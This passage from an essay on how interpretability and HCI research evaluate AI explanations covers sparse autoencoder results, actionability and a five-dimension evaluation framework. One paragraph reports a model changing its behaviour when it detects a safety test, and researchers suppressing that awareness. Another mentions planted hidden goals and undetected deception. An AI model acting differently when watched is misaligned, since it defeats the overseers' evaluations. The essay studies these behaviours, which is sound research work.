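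Researchers' concerns in the two fields also overlap. HCI researchers study convincing but false explanations when they measure overreliance or use placebos. In interpretability, Orgad and colleagues warn that people are unlikely to act on a correct explanation they can't understand. The fields differ in emphasis, which is easier to document for interpretability, where Leavitt and Morcos, and Jacovi and Goldberg, treat the convincing false explanation as a central danger.

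### Cost, ethics approval and publication norms

Experiments with people are slower and more expensive than tests on a computer. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this may discourage machine-learning researchers from running them, but they call the evidence anecdotal. Barez and colleagues list the time and expense of human studies as a bottleneck in their own proposals for evaluation. Neither group measured how often time or expense changed a researcher's plans. These constraints also can't be the whole explanation, because HCI researchers face them too and run the studies anyway.

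Human-subject studies require ethics approval. Even the questionnaire that Moshkovitz's team gave to 34 people went through Harvard's review board. Doshi-Velez and Kim count avoiding such approval as an advantage of tests without participants, but this does not show that researchers choose faithfulness tests for that reason.

The evidence about publication norms is somewhat better. Orgad and colleagues say that reviewers accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz's team analysed, 77 per cent proposed a new method. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped organise to showcase applications received surprisingly few papers about them. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability,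 21.8 per cent of submissions were criticised by at least one reviewer for lacking actionable results.

These observations suggest that the field rewards new methods more than evidence of their usefulness. But most of the observations are about applications in general, which don't have to include user studies. Norms may also reflect researchers' interests as much as shape them. A better test would compare reviewers' scores for similar papers with and without user studies.

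### The turn to practical tests

Since 2025, some interpretability researchers have begun to demand evidence of usefulness, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, tested whether these tools could help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

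Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders at tasks such as identifying misleading cues and poor-quality datasets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. A researcher who checked only how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations could have missed this failure.

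In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that might affect whether very powerful AI turns out well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the eventual goal and can be tested on current models. The announcement recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result.

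Barez and colleagues give an example of this approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, which let them observe how the model behaved without it. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised tests.

The new standard resembles HCI's because it judges an explanation by what it helps someone to do. But that person is usually a researcher, and sometimes no person is involved, as when a probe detects harmful prompts without anyone understanding the model any better. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, supports the new standard but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it represents.

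Orgad and colleagues want the whole field to adopt a version of this standard, which they call actionability. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. They also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training, not just with other interpretability methods. The CHIVE study made such a comparison by testing whether interpretability tools improved on simply reading the conversation.

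The right test of an explanation depends on the action it is meant to inform. If it is meant to help users make decisions, Orgad and colleagues ask for experiments with people. If it is meant to guide changes to a model, they ask for evidence that an intervention has the predicted effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged. For example, researchers who claim to have found the component that compares items when a language model sorts a list should be able to make the model swap two chosen items.

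Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. This is partly true, because an explanation with no connection to the model would rarely support a precise intervention. But an intervention can succeed even when the explanation that inspired it is wrong. For example, engineers can change a fact that a model states by editing layers where patching suggests the model doesn't store it.

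### Five kinds of evidence in one framework

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic explanations on five dimensions and argue that no single one is enough. They also argue that current practice often rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
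| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them matters |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed or a paraphrased input? | Agreement between runs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in predicting the model or fixing its errors |

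Two of the causal measures are simple ratios. If M is the model's performance on the behaviour, then:

necessity = 1 − M(without the components) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(with only the components) / M(whole model)

By these measures, Wang and colleagues' circuit for Mary and John has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its name-mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because the backup heads take over. Neither number measures whether studying the circuit helps a person predict GPT-2 small's behavior.

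The fifth dimension is meant to fill that gap. Besides prediction, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much an explanation increases people's chance of fixing an error, and whether different people interpret it in the same way. For agreement they suggest Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80 per cent of labels and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. A high value shows only that readers are consistent, because two people can agree perfectly on a wrong reading, such as taking a heatmap that highlights snow as evidence that the classifier relies on paws.

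The framework combines the two fields' standards, but its practical advice favours those of interpretability. Under human interpretability, Barez and colleagues recommend prioritising consistent descriptions of features for sparse autoencoders, whether the descriptions come from people or other models. For circuits, they recommend prioritising circuit-level descriptions and a trade-off between simplicity and how much the circuit explains. Neither recommendation requires anyone to predict or repair the model. Barez and colleagues say that these priorities don't exclude other measures, but a researcher short of time could easily follow them and never measure whether people benefit.

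Running every test may be too expensive, and the cut-offs for success are somewhat arbitrary. The results of human-subject studies also depend on who takes part, since an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

### Understanding before use

Some researchers think that interpretability should not have to prove its usefulness yet. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who argued in 2025 for curiosity-driven research because nobody can tell which techniques will be useful. Their paper gives examples that support him. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory that stores information under keys, and this idea later helped researchers develop ways to edit facts stored in models. Work on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

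These examples show that research without an obvious use can turn out to be useful, but they don't show how often, because they were chosen after they had succeeded. A fair estimate would also count the findings that never proved useful.

A separate argument concerns safety. Barez and colleagues report Leo Gao's 2025 case for what he calls ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain completely how a model works. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. A tool that finds the hidden goals researchers planted for a proxy task might still miss others in a new model. This is a good reason to want a complete account, though current methods are far from providing one. Gao suggests starting with lenient measures of progress and replacing them with stricter ones as methods improve.

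Moshkovitz and colleagues also make an exception for basic science. They mainly criticize methods that are claimed to help particular users, not research that studies a model's internals to understand deep learning. This distinction seems right. If a paper claims that a circuit will help doctors, doctors should test it, but a paper that only describes how a network adds numbers doesn't need that test.

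Even research without an immediate use needs to be falsifiable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies state testable hypotheses more often than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but fall short of the standard Leavitt and Morcos set. To make a testable claim about what causes a fault, researchers would need to identify a stable component, predict what will happen when they change it, and specify what result would prove them wrong. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they constructed sentences to confuse GPT-2 small.
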